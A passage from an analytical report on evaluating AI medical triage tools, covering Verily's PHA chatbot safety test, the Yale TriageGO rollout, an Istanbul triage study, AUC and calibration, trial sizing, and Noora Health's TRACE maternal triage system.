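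Verily then created 800 cases with the help of a language model. The company split a published handbook, Briggs' *Telephone Triage Protocols for Nurses*, into templates for different symptoms and levels of urgency, and combined these with invented patients who had varied medical and social histories. By the handbook's rules, 400 cases were urgent, 300 were non-urgent and 100 needed only self-care. A physician checked 200 of them for medical contradictions and for wording that gave the answer away. Verily later removed 26 near-duplicates and two patients under 18, which left 772 cases.

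In each case, a patient simulator built on a language model received a description of the patient and answered PHA's questions, revealing details only when asked. Five physicians then read the description, the medical background and the conversation, but not PHA's recommendation, and each chose a level of care. They practised emergency or internal medicine and had at least eight years' experience. Their most common choice counted as the correct answer, and ties generally went to the more urgent level. The scoring did not use the handbook's rating.

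PHA passed only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its result was below the limit, so an inconclusive result counted as a failure. With 406 urgent cases and a limit of 5%, this rule allowed at most 11 misses, and PHA had 28.

| Error | Cases | 95% confidence interval | Limit | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent case rated as less urgent | 28 of 406 (6.9%) | 4.6% to 9.8% | under 5% | No |
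| Non-urgent case sent to self-care | 56 of 305 (18.4%) | 14.2% to 23.2% | under 15% | No |
| Non-urgent or self-care case rated as more urgent | 40 of 364 (11.0%) | 8.0% to 14.7% | under 30% | Yes |

PHA recommended a non-urgent appointment in 27 of the 28 missed urgent cases and self-care in the other. Verily could not demonstrate that PHA's under-triage rates are low enough, but the true rates may still be within the limits, because both intervals begin slightly below them. Under this rule, a product with a true error rate near the limit would usually fail. For example, one that truly missed 4% of urgent cases would pass only about one time in nine.

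### Why a test that can be failed is informative

A company's own test supports a safety claim only if an unsafe product would probably have failed it. Verily's test meets that condition, largely because the company decided in advance what would count as an error. Under its plan, the main result was a miss rate of 6.9%. All five physicians agreed on only 409 of the 770 scored cases. On those, PHA missed 3 of 312 urgent cases (1.0%) and would have met all three limits, but the plan made this a supplementary result. If Verily could have chosen the answer key after seeing the results, it could have announced the lower rate and argued that only undisputed cases make a fair test.

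The 1% figure has some value. PHA missed 25 of the 94 urgent cases on which the physicians were not unanimous, and in some of those a sensible doctor might have given the same advice. But people with ambiguous symptoms use triage services too, and a figure that leaves them out can't measure how safe the service is. Scoring PHA against a single doctor would have been riskier still, because its rate of urgent under-triage ranged from 0% to 16% depending on the reviewer.

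Hiding PHA's recommendation from the physicians also mattered, because seeing it could have influenced their own. In *AI Agents for Conversational Patient Triage*, Rashidian, Li and colleagues (2025) showed two clinicians the urgency ratings from an earlier Verily triage system and asked them to explain any disagreement. The clinicians agreed with the system slightly more (kappas of 0.79 and 0.74) than with each other (0.72), perhaps because its ratings influenced theirs. The new study contains a similar contrast. In 99.7% of cases, most of the physicians who saw PHA's list of possible conditions found at least one appropriate condition on it. When a program compared PHA's list with the lists physicians had written themselves, it found a match in only 76% of cases, partly because it compared spellings and would have missed some synonyms.

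Freezing the version means the score applies to one particular product. If a company corrects errors during a test, its score mixes results from different versions. Verily also used new cases, whereas August AI scored its chatbot on vignettes whose answers were already public.

Verily published enough detail for outsiders to recalculate its percentages, including how many cases of each urgency PHA assigned to each level of care. *Validation of a Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) already reported both failures in the abstract that Verily submitted in June, so the journal's reviewers did not have to ask for them to be included. The Mount Sinai team posted its cases and conversations, but Verily's are available only on request from a Verily author, and without seeing them an outsider cannot check whether a particular case was urgent.

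The article also doesn't mention any public registration of the limits, so readers have to trust Verily that it set them before the test. The failure makes Verily's account easier to believe, because a company choosing a limit afterwards would be unlikely to pick 5% for a product that scored 6.9%.

Verily chose the limits itself, since no accepted standard exists for remote triage of adults. The company based the 5% limit partly on guidance from trauma surgeons and partly on error rates in related studies. It also reasoned that nobody can avoid every miss without examining the patient. PHA would have passed the urgent test with the same answers if the limit had been 10%. A buyer who reads that a product "met its prespecified safety criteria" therefore needs to know what the criteria were and why the company chose them.

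### Where the test may flatter PHA

Verily funded the study and took part in every stage of it, and all eight authors were employees with equity in the company. Such an interest usually raises the suspicion that favorable results are overstated, which is a reason to look more closely at the limit that PHA met. It casts little doubt on the two failures.

The over-triage rate of 11% combines two very different rates. PHA overstated the urgency of 17 of 305 non-urgent cases (5.6%) and 23 of 59 self-care cases (39%). The combined rate is low because Verily deliberately included few self-care cases. In practice, the rate would depend on who uses the product. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) used 45 cases from real people who had described their symptoms in an online community. Two were emergencies, 30 needed ordinary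 care and 13 needed only self-care. With that mix, PHA's over-triage rate would be about 16%, still well within the limit. If three quarters of the users without an urgent problem needed only self-care, it would be about 31%.

The large share of urgent cases, 53% of the total, is a smaller problem. Each under-triage rate is a share of the cases at one level of urgency, so adding urgent cases does not by itself raise or lower it. Verily would also have needed about 9,000 cases to find 400 urgent ones at the online community's rate. Adding urgent cases does inflate the share of alarms that are correct. That share was 96% in the test, but it would be about 30% at the same error rates in a service where 2% of contacts are urgent.

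Cases that a language model helped to write may be more typical than real ones, as Patwardhan concedes. They may also resemble each other, because many came from the same templates. The confidence intervals should therefore probably be wider than published, as with the repeated vignettes in the Mount Sinai test. Wider intervals would not improve the under-triage results, because they make a limit harder to meet.

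The simulated patients are probably the weakest part of the test. In their published prompt, Rashidian and colleagues instruct the simulator to use everyday words, mention one or two symptoms at a time, and withhold severity and duration until asked. This makes the simulated patient harder to assess than a finished vignette. But they also tell it to assume that it does not have any symptom missing from its description, and never to reply that the information is unavailable. A real patient asked whether the pain spreads to the arm may be unsure or start talking about something else, whereas the simulated patient clearly answers no if its description doesn't mention that symptom.

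Two clinicians judged the simulator's answers consistent with the description in 97.7% of 519 conversations. This shows that the simulator follows the description, but doesn't show that it behaves like a real patient. The clinicians' questionnaire counted self-contradiction as a fault, although real patients contradict themselves. The descriptions in that evaluation came from real medical records, whereas those in the PHA test were invented.

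In a study that Ranji discusses in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, some failures appeared to arise because real users typed in incomplete information or misinterpreted the first reply. Developers can make simulated patients less articulate, as *TriageSim* (2026) does by varying traits such as country of origin and how often the speaker stumbles over words. The benchmark in *ELICITED* (2026) logs each fact that a triage system draws out and when the patient disclosed it. With such a log, Verily could tell whether PHA missed an urgent case because it never asked the decisive question or because it misjudged the answer, two problems that need different fixes.

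Two further details probably helped PHA. Every simulated patient had a record of a medical visit in the past year, which many young adults would not have. The physicians also read conversations in which PHA had asked the questions, though they did not see its recommendation. Verily removed wording that directly implied a level of care, but a series of questions about chest pain still shows what the software was checking for and could move a physician's rating closer to PHA's.

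PHA's miss rate with real users could therefore well be higher than 6.9%. It could also be lower, because Verily's clinical team added hard-to-triage symptoms that are often harmless but sometimes dangerous. Only a study with real users can settle this. *SymptomAI* (Breda and Sunshine, 2026) describes a nationwide study of this kind for a Google symptom interviewer, but it focuses on diagnosis rather than urgency.

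### What happens when the model changes

The results apply only to the locked version, and it is unclear whether the public ever used it. On 12 March 2026, five days before the release date of the tested model, Verily (2026) announced a trial version of a symptom assessment feature in its consumer app. Cha, Masterson and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI fit for healthcare?*, describe a sequence of steps in that feature that closely resembles PHA's, but they do not mention PHA, and Patwardhan does not mention the feature. People who use the app cannot tell from these texts whether the 6.9% applies to them.

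A developer also cannot keep a tested version running forever if it depends on another company's model. OpenAI retires its models, and they stop accepting requests once shut down. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asks whether the general name "gpt-5-mini" will keep working after the planned shutdown of the August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini in December 2026, and which version the name will then refer to. If a product calls a model by its general name, the model can change without any change to the product's code. Calling a dated version prevents this, but only until that version is shut down.

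A newer model is not necessarily safer. Kopka and colleagues gave their 45 cases to 22 versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and found no overall improvement with newer releases. In the April 2025 data, o4-mini-high got 69% right, and nearly a third of its errors were under-triage. GPT-5.2 with reasoning, tested the following January, got only 52% right, and all but one of its 217 errors were over-triage. A company that moved from the first model to the second would get far fewer under-triage errors but more over-triage errors. GPT-5 was the only model that ever missed one of the two emergencies. Two cases are too few to rank the models, but they show that a newer model can miss an emergency that older ones caught.

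Pulse, a British publication for general practitioners, reported that OpenAI responded to the Mount Sinai results by saying it continuously updates and refines its model. Such updates are a fair reason to doubt that any earlier result still holds, whether it is the 52% miss rate or a favourable one.

A new test is due after any change that could alter the advice a patient gets. A new underlying model qualifies, even if its maker presents it as a minor upgrade. A new setting for the same model can also qualify. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* page lists five levels of reasoning, and the main text of Verily's study does not state which one PHA used. New instructions, different follow-up questions and revised rules for spotting emergencies can qualify too. Verily's consumer feature has an adjustable "conservativeness score", which makes it favour a doctor's visit over self-care when in doubt. Lowering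 that score could increase under-triage even if the model stayed the same. PHA would also need a new test if retrieval of real medical records were switched on, because the locked version did not use it. Cha and colleagues write that Verily vets and approves every update through formal change controls, but they do not specify which updates lead to a new test.

After a small change, a developer can rerun the old cases and ask physicians to review those in which the recommendation has changed. The developer should run each case several times, because some models in the ChatGPT comparison gave inconsistent advice on more than 40% of the cases. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes this kind of comparison, in which the same simulated users talked to chatbots built on different models. It also reports a problem in early rounds with a Kenyan health chatbot, where every simulated user wrote from the same WhatsApp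 contact, so the chatbot carried information over from one patient to the next.

PHA needs to be tested on new cases after a larger change, or to support a claim that it now meets its limits, because Verily's engineers may have tuned it to the 28 urgent cases it missed. The limits and the scoring rule should stay the same, since a company could otherwise loosen them after a failure and pass without improving its product.

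## AI advice to triage nurses in emergency departments: what trials show

A chatbot such as PHA advises patients directly, but triage software in an emergency department usually advises a nurse, who makes the decision. The advice can help or harm patients only if the nurse accepts it, so evaluators need to test the nurse and the software together. Taylor, Chmura and colleagues (2025) did so in three emergency departments of the Yale New Haven Health System in Connecticut. Their NEJM AI paper, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care*, reports that after the tool was introduced, nurses recognised more of the critically ill patients and patients moved through the departments faster. But other things changed in those departments during the same months, and the study's design can't fully separate their effects from the tool's.

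### What happened when the tool arrived

The tool, sold as TriageGO, is a risk score, not an agent. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the economics of the same rollout, describes how it works. From the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems, the tool calculates the probability of three outcomes: death in hospital or admission to intensive care (counted as one outcome), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. If either of the first two probabilities passes a set threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2 on the five-level urgency scale. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission to hospital. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation, and may assign a different level.

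The departments started using the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before each launch with the 180 days after it, a total of 174,648 visits.

| Level the nurse assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (most urgent) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 (least urgent) | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
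| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

The main change was that nurses put far fewer patients in the middle level, where waits tend to be longest, and far more in the lowest two, which often lead to a fast track. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other measured factors, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool.

*What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a press article that quotes the paper at length, adds that the nurses' sensitivity for patients who later died in hospital or needed intensive care rose. This is the most impressive result because the share of patients in levels 1 and 2 also fell, so the nurses were not simply rating more people as urgent. They seem to have become better at telling sick patients from less sick ones. The study did not follow patients after they left the department, so it can't show whether any of them were healthier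 as a result.

### What else changed

A before-and-after comparison assumes that, without the tool, the later period would have been like the earlier one. That is a strong assumption in an emergency department. If the first and last dates of the rollout are launch dates, the 180 days before the first launch ran from late November 2020 to May 2021, and the 180 days after it ran to mid-November. For the last launch, the study compared October to April with April to October. So in at least two of the three departments, the "before" period was mostly winter and the "after" period mostly summer. One of those winters also included a severe wave of Covid-19. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that seasonal trends may have affected their results.

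The number of visits also rose by 7,840, while the number of patients in levels 1 and 2 hardly changed. Perhaps nurses learned from the tool to recognise mild cases, or perhaps people with minor problems returned to emergency departments as the pandemic eased. If every additional visit had been a mild case and nothing else had changed, the share of patients in levels 4 and 5 would have risen from 23.9% to 30.4% without the tool. It rose to 35.4%, so even this extreme assumption leaves 5 percentage points of the increase unexplained. The tool is the obvious candidate, but how much of the shift it caused is unknown.

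Levin and colleagues go further and write that the efficiency gains created the capacity for all the additional visits, an increase they put at 9.6% after excluding patients who left early. Their own economic model does not support this, because in it they assume that a crowded department delivers a fixed number of patient-hours, so stays that are 5% shorter make room for only about 5% more patients. Median stay is only a rough guide to total hours, but something other than the tool probably accounts for much of the remaining increase.

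Statistical adjustment can account only for factors that were recorded. According to the press article, the sickest patients' wait for critical care fell by more than two hours. That wait depends heavily on whether the intensive care unit has a free bed, which a triage tool does not control. Hospitals also tend to change several things at once. Inspira Health, a US hospital group, introduced another AI triage tool, KATE, in mid-2024, and its under-triage rate for high-risk patients fell from 51.1% to 39.9%. But the group also created two new nursing roles, one to manage patient flow and one for resuscitation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI and triage redesign inside Inspira Health's emergency department transformation*. The two percentages therefore do not measure how much of the improvement came from the software.

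A before-and-after comparison still shows whether nurses will work with a tool at all, and a sharp rise in missed emergencies after the launch would have been a good reason to switch TriageGO off. But such a comparison does not justify causal claims. Xi (2026) gave a summary of the Yale study a headline that begins *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI) led to improved triaging accuracy*, where "led to" should have been "were followed by".

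### Nurses who agreed with the tool

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses with one another. Those who often agreed with the tool generally did better than the tool alone, and those who seldom agreed did worse. The researchers point out that the nurses who agreed may simply have been better nurses, so this comparison doesn't show that nurses should override the advice less often.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each patient is either urgent or not, the tool classifies 80% of patients correctly, and its errors are unrelated to the nurses' errors. A nurse who is right 90% of the time will agree with the tool on 74% of patients (both right on 72%, both wrong on 2%). A nurse who is right 70% of the time will agree with it on 62%. The more accurate nurse agrees with the tool more often even if neither nurse sees its advice.

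A study could measure the effect of the advice by having nurses record a rating before they see the recommendation and a final rating afterwards. Comparing the two would show how often nurses corrected a wrong rating after seeing the advice and how often they abandoned a correct one. This would help show whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors.

The researchers conclude that nurses and AI may work better together than either alone. Research at Mount Sinai gives some reason to doubt this. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, nurses predicting at triage whether a patient would be admitted had a sensitivity of 64.8%, compared with 70.8% for a machine-learning model. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone. Both findings may be right, because predicting admission is an easier and less important task than recognising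 a dying patient.

### The developers' part in the study

The study was not independent of the product. Scott Levin, a co-author, helped develop the tool and co-founded a company, Stocastic, to sell it. Another co-author, Jeremiah Hinson, was Stocastic's chief medical officer. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022) reports that Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics business, then acquired the company and the tool. Radiometer, which now sells the technology, belongs to the Danaher Corporation, as does Beckman Coulter.

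Danaher paid for the follow-up, in which Levin and colleagues declare that Levin, Hinson and Johns Hopkins University are entitled to royalties, that Levin and Hinson work for a Danaher company, and that Taylor has research funding from Beckman Coulter. The follow-up estimates that a crowded hospital could pay up to $66.02 per visit for a tool that makes its emergency department 5% more efficient and still break even. If each additional patient costs as much as the average one, the break-even price is $4.69. The economic model is public, so a hospital can enter its own numbers, but both estimates depend on the tool delivering the efficiency gain.

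The results may still be correct, and few people other than the developers would have had the access or patience to install a tool in three departments and study it for years. But the interests involved all favor the same conclusion, and the design leaves the analysts many choices, such as which other factors to adjust for. Randomization would remove the most important of these choices.

### Randomising departments instead of patients

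Assigning individual patients at random, as drug trials usually do, works badly for triage advice. A nurse who has seen the tool's recommendations for a hundred patients may rate the next one differently even without a recommendation. And if the tool shortens the stay of half the patients, it frees beds for the other half, so the trial would underestimate its effect.

A *cluster-randomised* trial avoids both problems by assigning whole departments. Half of them, chosen at random, get the tool, and the rest continue as before over the same months, so a winter wave of infections affects both groups. In a *stepped-wedge* trial, all departments start without the tool and switch to it one after another in random order, so in any month of the rollout some have the tool and others don't. Hospitals often prefer this design because every department eventually gets the tool.

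| Design | Who gets the tool | What it controls for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Every department, from its launch | Lasting differences between departments | Anything else that changes at the same time |
| Cluster-randomised | A random half of the departments | Trends that affect all departments | Needs many departments |
| Stepped-wedge | Every department, in random order | Trends that affect all departments, if the analysis models them correctly | Takes longer and depends more on the statistical model |

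The Connecticut departments also started using the tool at different times, somewhat as in a stepped-wedge trial. But the study compared each department with its own past, although it could have compared departments that had the tool with those still waiting. Even randomising the order would not have helped much with only three departments. They can start in only six orders, compared with 720 for six departments, so a pattern that perfectly favours the tool would come up by chance one time in six.

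### A randomised trial in Istanbul?

Randomised evidence on AI triage is scarce. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reviews six studies, none of which was randomised. The review is also a weak source. Its abstract states that machine learning "reduced mis-triage rates by 0.3-8.9%". The 0.3 comes from a Chinese study in which the rate fell from 1.2% to 0.9%. The 8.9% appears to be the Ada app's under-triage rate in a German study, not a reduction.

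*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) seems to fill the gap. The study ran for 23 days in autumn 2024 at an Istanbul hospital with about 3,000 emergency visits a day. Nurses triaged 6,000 adults with Infermedica's software, 6,000 with the Emergency Severity Index and 6,000 with the Manchester Triage System, a set of flowcharts common in Europe. According to the abstract, Boğa randomised the patients. Compared with the Manchester group, the Infermedica group had 61% lower odds of dying in the department (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47). Complications occurred in 4.42% of the Infermedica group and 10.25% of the Manchester group.

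According to the methods section, a computer picked 18,000 patients at random from those eligible, and the hospital then allocated them among the three systems while "controlling for age and sex distributions". This differs from a randomised trial, in which patients are allocated at random. Only random allocation would make the three groups resemble each other in everything except the triage system, and so support a claim about cause. Selecting patients at random makes the 18,000 resemble the hospital's other patients. The study also left out anyone who visited more than once during the 23 days. Nobody can know that when a patient first arrives, so at least some of the selection must have happened afterwards.

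The number of deaths is even harder to explain. A confidence interval as narrow as 0.32 to 0.47 requires roughly 400 or more deaths among the 12,000 patients in the two groups, which is over 3%. Death rates inside emergency departments are normally far lower, even with the sickest patients included, and this study excluded patients who had unstable vital signs or needed immediate life-saving treatment. The article also defines "recovered" to include patients who died in the department. This is presumably a drafting error, but it makes the outcome data less credible.

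The study also counted only deaths in the department. If one triage system moves patients to a ward sooner, some deaths will happen on the ward and go uncounted. Deaths within 30 days would have been a better measure. Because the study excluded the patients in most danger, it could not test whether the software recognises them, which is the main purpose of triage.

Boğa concedes that the study cannot firmly establish causes. Infermedica advertises it as an "Independent study", with the 61% as a key finding. The label may well be accurate, since the hospital ran the study rather than the vendor, but independence does not resolve the uncertainty about causes. Until somebody publishes the allocation method and the raw counts of deaths, it would be unwise to treat the 61% as an effect of the software.

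### What an AUC of 0.874 means

Much of the research on AI triage runs a model on patient records, without showing its advice to a nurse, and checks whether it gives higher risk scores to the patients who turned out to be seriously ill. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning Compared With Conventional Triage* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, Journal of Medical Internet Research, October 2026), a meta-analysis of this work, included 27 studies. Only four were similar enough to combine for the outcome that matters most, critical illness or deterioration in adults. Their pooled AUC was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898).

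AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. For this model, that probability is about seven in eight. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

That is good, but a nurse has to decide whether the one patient in front of her can wait, not choose between pairs of patients. A risk score helps with that decision only once someone has set a threshold above which a patient counts as urgent, and the AUC does not depend on that threshold. The next table shows three thresholds for one model with an AUC of 0.874, in a department with 10,000 visits and 200 critically ill patients. It assumes that the scores of the critically ill patients and those of the other patients follow bell curves of equal width.

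| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Critically ill patients missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 49% | 95% | 102 | 490 |
| Medium | 78% | 80% | 44 | 1,960 |
| Low | 95% | 49% | 10 | about 5,000 |

A vendor could truthfully quote the same AUC for all three thresholds. With the high threshold, the model misses half of the critically ill patients, and with the low one it raises an alarm for half of the patients who are not critically ill. Two models can also have the same AUC even though one is better at the threshold a hospital uses. Ashour and colleagues likewise write that a good AUC does not establish superiority at clinically relevant thresholds.

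*Calibration* is a separate property. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 become critically ill. Suppose a model moves to a new hospital and all its scores come out at half the true risk. The order of the patients stays the same, so the AUC does not change. But if the hospital flags everyone above 10%, a patient with a true risk of 15% now scores 7.5% and goes to the waiting room. A tool like TriageGO, which uses thresholds to turn probabilities into urgency levels, can fail in this way. Ashour and colleagues found that poor reporting of calibration was one of the main weaknesses of the studies they reviewed.

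Another was the lack of *external validation*, which means testing a model in hospitals that supplied none of the data used to build it. The four pooled results differed by much more than chance would explain (I², the share of the variation that reflects real differences between studies, was 94.4%). The meta-analysis estimates that the AUC in a new setting would probably lie between 0.803 and 0.922, but this range is uncertain because it is based on only four studies.

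TriageGO's results are harder to apply to other hospitals because its developers fit the algorithm separately to each one. Taylor and colleagues see this as a strength and suggest that AI tools in health care may do best when developers tailor them to a site. They may be right, but a fourth hospital would get a model that nobody has tested, and the results from the first three would come from related but different models. That hospital should at least check the new model's sensitivity and calibration on its own recent records before any nurse sees the advice.

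In four studies that compared an AI-assisted model with an alternative on the same patients, the AI-assisted model had the higher AUC, by 0.065 to 0.120. To show what such a gain might mean, Ashour and colleagues modelled a department with 10,000 visits and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness, along with 45 to 120 more false alarms. They present these figures, which nobody has observed in a hospital, as scenarios that depend on assumed thresholds and rates of illness.

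### How large a trial would have to be

A trial could test such a projection, but critical illness is uncommon, and missed critical illness is rarer still. As an illustration, nurses without the tool might miss 60 critically ill patients per 10,000 visits, and the tool might reduce this to 35. These rates would fit a department where 2% of patients are critically ill and the tool raises sensitivity from 70% to 82.5%. The reduction of 25 is in the middle of the range that Ashour and colleagues project.

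The usual formula for the number of visits needed in each arm of the trial is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of missed cases. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With 0.0060 and 0.0035, the formula gives about 11,900 visits per arm. The researchers would expect about 71 missed cases in one arm and 42 in the other.

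The number of visits needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. A trial would need about 4,400 visits per arm if the tool prevented 38 misses per 10,000 visits, but about 58,500 if it prevented 12. A hospital that compared 2,000 visits using the tool with 2,000 others would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the fall from 60 to 35 misses per 10,000. A pilot of that size that reports no increase in missed emergencies is therefore weak evidence about the tool's effect on them.

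All these figures assume that visits are independent, but visits to the same department are not, because one department may have more experienced nurses or sicker patients than another. The correction is the same one that reduced the 64 emergency answers of ChatGPT Health to about six independent cases. If each department contributes *m* visits, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many visits, so even a tiny ρ has a large effect when *m* is large. If ρ is 0.001, departments' true rates of missed cases typically differ from the average of 60 by about 24. With 5,000 visits per department, the trial then needs six times as many visits, about 71,000 per arm, and so 15 departments in each arm. Running the trial for longer would not help much, because under these assumptions it needs at least 12 departments per arm however many patients each one sees.

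The Yale study had more than 80,000 visits in each comparison group, enough to meet the larger target, but it covered only three departments, and such a trial would need about 30. A trial of that size is expensive but may be justified for software that vendors hope to install in hundreds of hospitals. Smaller trials can still measure frequent outcomes such as waiting times.

### What researchers have to disclose

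Two reporting guidelines cover the information that readers most often find missing from such studies. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers early evaluations of AI decision support with real patients, before any large trial. Researchers who follow it should describe the version of the system and any changes made during the study, the users and their training, how often users followed the advice, and any errors, malfunctions or risks to patients. CONSORT-AI, from 2020, extends the general guideline for randomised trials. Researchers who follow it should report the version of the algorithm, how staff selected and entered the data, what happened when data were missing or poor, how the output contributed to decisions, and an analysis of the system's errors. They must also state whether and how others can access the system or its code.

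Both guidelines cover only what researchers report, so a badly designed study can comply with every item. The general guideline that CONSORT-AI extends also requires researchers to report how they generated the random allocation and who assigned the patients, which readers would want to know about the Istanbul study. Under the item on versions, researchers testing TriageGO would have to identify the model at each hospital separately, because no two hospitals run the same one.

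## Noora Health's maternal triage service: auditing errors in live use

Families who take a newborn home from a public hospital in India can often send questions over WhatsApp to nurses at Noora Health, a non-profit that trains relatives to care for patients. The service receives more than 50,000 medical questions each month, mostly about pregnancy and newborns. The nurses' most urgent task is to spot patients who need to see a doctor in person at once, and software now helps them do it. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* why they replaced the first version of that software and how they made the second easier to audit. The second version catches many more emergencies, but it still missed nearly one in five in their own test.

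The software advises the nurses and never writes to patients. Noora Health wants it to ensure that the nurses answer the most urgent questions first. If it misses an emergency, the result is usually a delay, because a nurse still reads the message when its turn comes. That delay could be long, since a team of 20 handles about 10,000 messages a day from India, Bangladesh and Indonesia, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Strengthening Maternal and Infant Care through GenAI Mobile Messaging*.

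### Why a rationale for each message was not enough

The first version was an LLM with a list of danger signs in its prompt. It labelled each message as an emergency or not and wrote a rationale, and nurses could override the label. Infinitus promises a similar record of its model's reasoning and calls it auditable. But Noora's staff could analyse mistakes only by reading the rationales one at a time, which was impractical with tens of thousands of messages a month. Noora plans to expand the service tenfold by 2028, according to its application in MIT Solve's *Mobile Care Companion Platform* (2025).

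When a model understands a message but labels it wrongly, as ChatGPT Health did with ketoacidosis, its rationale does not show the cause of the error, even to a careful reader. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested LLMs on 3,153 real messages to a maternal health service in India, many of them in Indian languages but typed in Latin letters. One user asked in Hindi what to do and what to avoid in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o's rationale correctly described this as a general inquiry, but it labelled the message "insufficient information" instead of "non-emergency". When another model mislabelled Hindi messages in Latin letters, a separate LLM judged that the model's reasoning showed an adequate understanding of the message 73% of the time, compared with 26% for Telugu.

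Repairs were also slow because one prompt contained the instructions for both reading messages and identifying emergencies. Changing one danger sign could affect the model's answers to unrelated messages, so Noora had to repeat the full evaluation before every change. The list of danger signs was also cruder than the clinicians' method. They followed an unwritten decision tree based on combinations of symptoms and the stage of pregnancy.

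### Extraction first, then rules

The second version, called TRACE, went into use in June 2026. It separates reading the message from making the medical decision. An LLM, Gemini 2.5 Flash, translates the message into English, then identifies the patient's symptoms using a vocabulary in which Noora's clinicians matched 745 everyday phrases to 184 standard symptoms. For example, "bachcha move nahi kar raha" becomes "reduced fetal movement". The model also extracts context, such as the trimester or the baby's age.

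An ordinary program then applies fixed rules to the symptoms, the context and the patient's record. The clinicians wrote 231 rules, of which 141 depend on symptoms alone. For example, a seizure is always an emergency. The other 90 rules require a second symptom or a particular context. Burning urination during pregnancy counts as an emergency only if the patient also has a fever, and reduced fetal movement counts only from the second trimester. The same symptoms and context always lead to the same decision, which nobody can guarantee when an LLM decides.

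Jagga and colleagues give an example of an emergency that TRACE missed. The message, in English, reads "Pregnant woman's blood pressure has increased, BP is 167". A reading this high in pregnancy can signal pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication. An auditor can look for the error in four places.

| Step | Result for this message | Possible error at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The English text quoted above | The translation changes the symptom or the number |
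| Symptoms | Severe hypertension | The model overlooks or invents a symptom, or the vocabulary lacks it |
| Context | Pregnant; enrolled in the general health programme; no due date on record | The model infers the wrong context, or the record is out of date |
| Rules | No rule applies, so TRACE does not flag the message | A rule is missing, too narrow or too broad |

The model correctly identified the symptom and the patient's pregnancy. The error was in the last step, where the rule for severe hypertension covered only women Noora had enrolled as high-risk pregnancies. The clinicians can fix this by extending the rule to all pregnant patients, without changing the prompt.

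Other mistakes arose earlier in the process. One patient wrote that her operation date had passed and that she had completed nine months. TRACE missed this because its vocabulary had no entry for an overdue pregnancy. Another asked what to do about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs, and the model extracted "breathing difficulty" as the mother's symptom, which caused a false alarm. Clinicians can add the missing entry, but the machine-learning team has to fix the error behind the false alarm. The model also writes a short rationale for each extraction, but this may not reveal why it made a mistake, so extraction is still harder to audit than the rules.

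Checking the translation requires the original message and someone who can read it. Khullar and colleagues found that translating messages from Indian scripts into English slightly worsened triage in both models they tested, but it helped with messages typed in Latin letters. An auditor who sees only the English text could blame a rule for an error that the translation caused.

Since June the clinicians have added 48 rules. Jagga and colleagues write that they can do this without causing regressions (new errors in cases that the system used to handle correctly) and without a new evaluation. The first claim is too strong because, although a new rule can't change what the LLM extracts, it can raise false alarms, especially if it relies on a symptom that the model often extracts wrongly. A new vocabulary entry does change what the LLM receives. TRACE's design makes new rules easy to check, because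 Noora can store the symptoms and context extracted from its test messages and run the new rules on them without using the LLM. The paper reports no such check, so its test results apply only to the earlier rules, not the ones the nurses rely on now.

### What a recall of 0.810 means

The test used 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies. Besides the two versions of the service, Jagga and colleagues tested an LLM that received the new rules in its prompt but still made the decision itself. The counts below follow from the rates they published. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are true emergencies, and F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR / (P + R).

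| System | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 64 of 147 | 44 of 280 | 0.565 | 0.654 | 0.606 |
| LLM with the rules in its prompt | 24 of 147 | 87 of 280 | 0.837 | 0.586 | 0.689 |
| TRACE | 28 of 147 | 73 of 280 | 0.810 | 0.620 | 0.702 |

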